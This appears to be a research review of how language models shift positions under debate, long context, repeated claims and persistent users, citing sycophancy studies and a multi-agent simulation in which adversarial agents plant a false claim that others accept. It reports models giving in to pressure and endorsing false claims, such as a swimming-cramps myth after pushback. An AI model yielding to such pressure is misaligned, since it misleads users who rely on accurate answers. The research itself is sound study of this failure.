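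The two explanations, from papers that share an author (Itai Shapira), are compatible. Rewarding agreement may teach a model to give too much weight to what users say, even when the user isn't watching. This would explain why the private grader made so little difference and why a user's claim had more influence than a friend's. It would not explain why an expert's claim had even more influence than a user's, which fits better with updating on evidence.

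### Ten rounds of debate

Long conversations can change a model's position far more than a single sentence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, the figure rose to 72.7%.

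The questions were moral dilemmas and safety queries. The researchers chose safety queries that one model complied with and another refused. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, so a change of position doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepted a false claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points against its initial position, which suggests that many of the changes were more than small shifts across the midpoint.

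Repetition may have contributed, but the debates do not isolate its effect, because the other model could bring new arguments in every round and GPT-5's own replies stayed in its context. In a separate comparison of conversations of two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early. Familiarity could produce that pattern, since later repetitions make little difference to surprisal. The pattern would also appear if the other model used its best arguments first. The choices GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made in related tasks kept changing as the conversations grew longer, which neither explanation predicts on its own.

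Geng and colleagues gave models long political texts, then replaced the sentences most closely related to each survey question with a redaction marker. Even with the 200 most relevant sentences removed from conservative texts, 90% of Grok 4's answers still shifted. The change therefore did not require repeated exposure to particular claims, and the general outlook of the text may have been enough.

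Whether a long prompt makes a model more agreeable depends on what it contains. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation came from a different user. Long analytical text with no information about a user lowered it slightly.

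### Repeated messages on a shared board

An experiment in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) comes closer to varying repetition. It used logs from a simulation in which AI agents schedule meetings through a shared message board. Adversarial agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where another agent had believed the claim, Chidichimo removed selected messages and asked that agent again.

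To choose the messages, Chidichimo measured how much Llama-3.3-70B favoured the false answer with different messages present. A message is necessary if removing it lowers this support, and sufficient if it provides most of the support when it is the only message left. When a claim is repeated, each copy can be sufficient while none is necessary, because removing one leaves the others in place. Chidichimo calls such messages redundant and classified 188 of the 220 cases as redundant.

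| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| An equal number of random messages | 41% |
| The selected messages | 2% |

The selected removals deleted an average of 8.2 of 16.8 messages and raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. Deleting one copy of a false claim therefore does little good, and a moderator has to find nearly all of the copies.

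The drop from 58% to 2% does not measure the effect of repetition, though, because removing the selected messages left few or no copies of the claim, which took away its content as well as the repetition. The random removals are more informative. If the selected messages were all copies of the false claim, removing 8.2 of the 16.8 messages at random would leave about four copies. In that case, halving the number of copies lowered false answers only from 58% to 41%. That fits the diminishing returns in the experiments with up to 1,000 copies, but the inference is rough because random removal also deletes true messages that could have corrected the error.

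Measuring the effect of repetition directly would require leaving only one copy and asking the original agent again. Chidichimo scored single messages, but with Llama, and he capped the support score at 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1. If one copy reached the cap, the score would not reflect any added support from seven more.

Repetition could also have been evidence to these agents, because they may have had no information showing that the adversaries' messages were not independent reports.

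### Users who keep insisting

The most direct test of repetition would have a user state a false claim, then state it again without adding anything. Experiments on persistent users tend to change the content from turn to turn. In *SPINE* (2026), a benchmark of sustained pressure, another model plays the user and is told never to repeat an argument and to add a new argument, example or detail every turn. This makes the conversations more realistic, but a model that gives in may have responded to the latest argument rather than to the repetition of the claim.

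*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation in which the user assumes that swimming right after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps. The model corrects this and maintains the correction through three rounds of pushback, but endorses the claim on the fifth turn. One example cannot show whether familiarity, pressure or chance variation was responsible.

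More support for a claim does not always make a model more likely to accept it. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) varied how many fake sources a user cited on medical questions and measured how often models gave in.

| Fake sources cited | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| More than one | 3.08% | 5.67% |

In single messages, models accepted the user's claim more often when it appeared better supported, as expected if they treat support as evidence. In conversations of several turns, they accepted it most often when the user offered no sources. Social pressure or familiarity could explain the second result. But fake sources may also have given the models something specific to check and reject, and the conversations differed from the single messages in more than how often the claim appeared.

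Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice and kept asking it to answer again. By the tenth turn it had corrected only three, whereas stating the right answer once corrected 75% to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the wording. A tentative "I think it's" followed by the answer worked about as well as a plain statement. Because a single mention can correct most of the answers, it leaves little room for further mentions to change them. An experiment on restated claims would do better to use claims that the model resists at first, and to measure its confidence as well as its answer.

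A study of whether repetition alone makes a model agree more would need to confirm that the user's later messages add nothing new. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses a second model to judge whether a user's message contains substantive new evidence or reasoning, counting only material that is novel, credible and meaningful. A bare restatement should fail this check. If a model still agreed more after each restatement, new arguments could not be the reason, but the user's insistence might have signalled confidence or a wish for agreement. Putting the repetitions in a spelling exercise, where the user isn't asserting the claim, would remove both signals.
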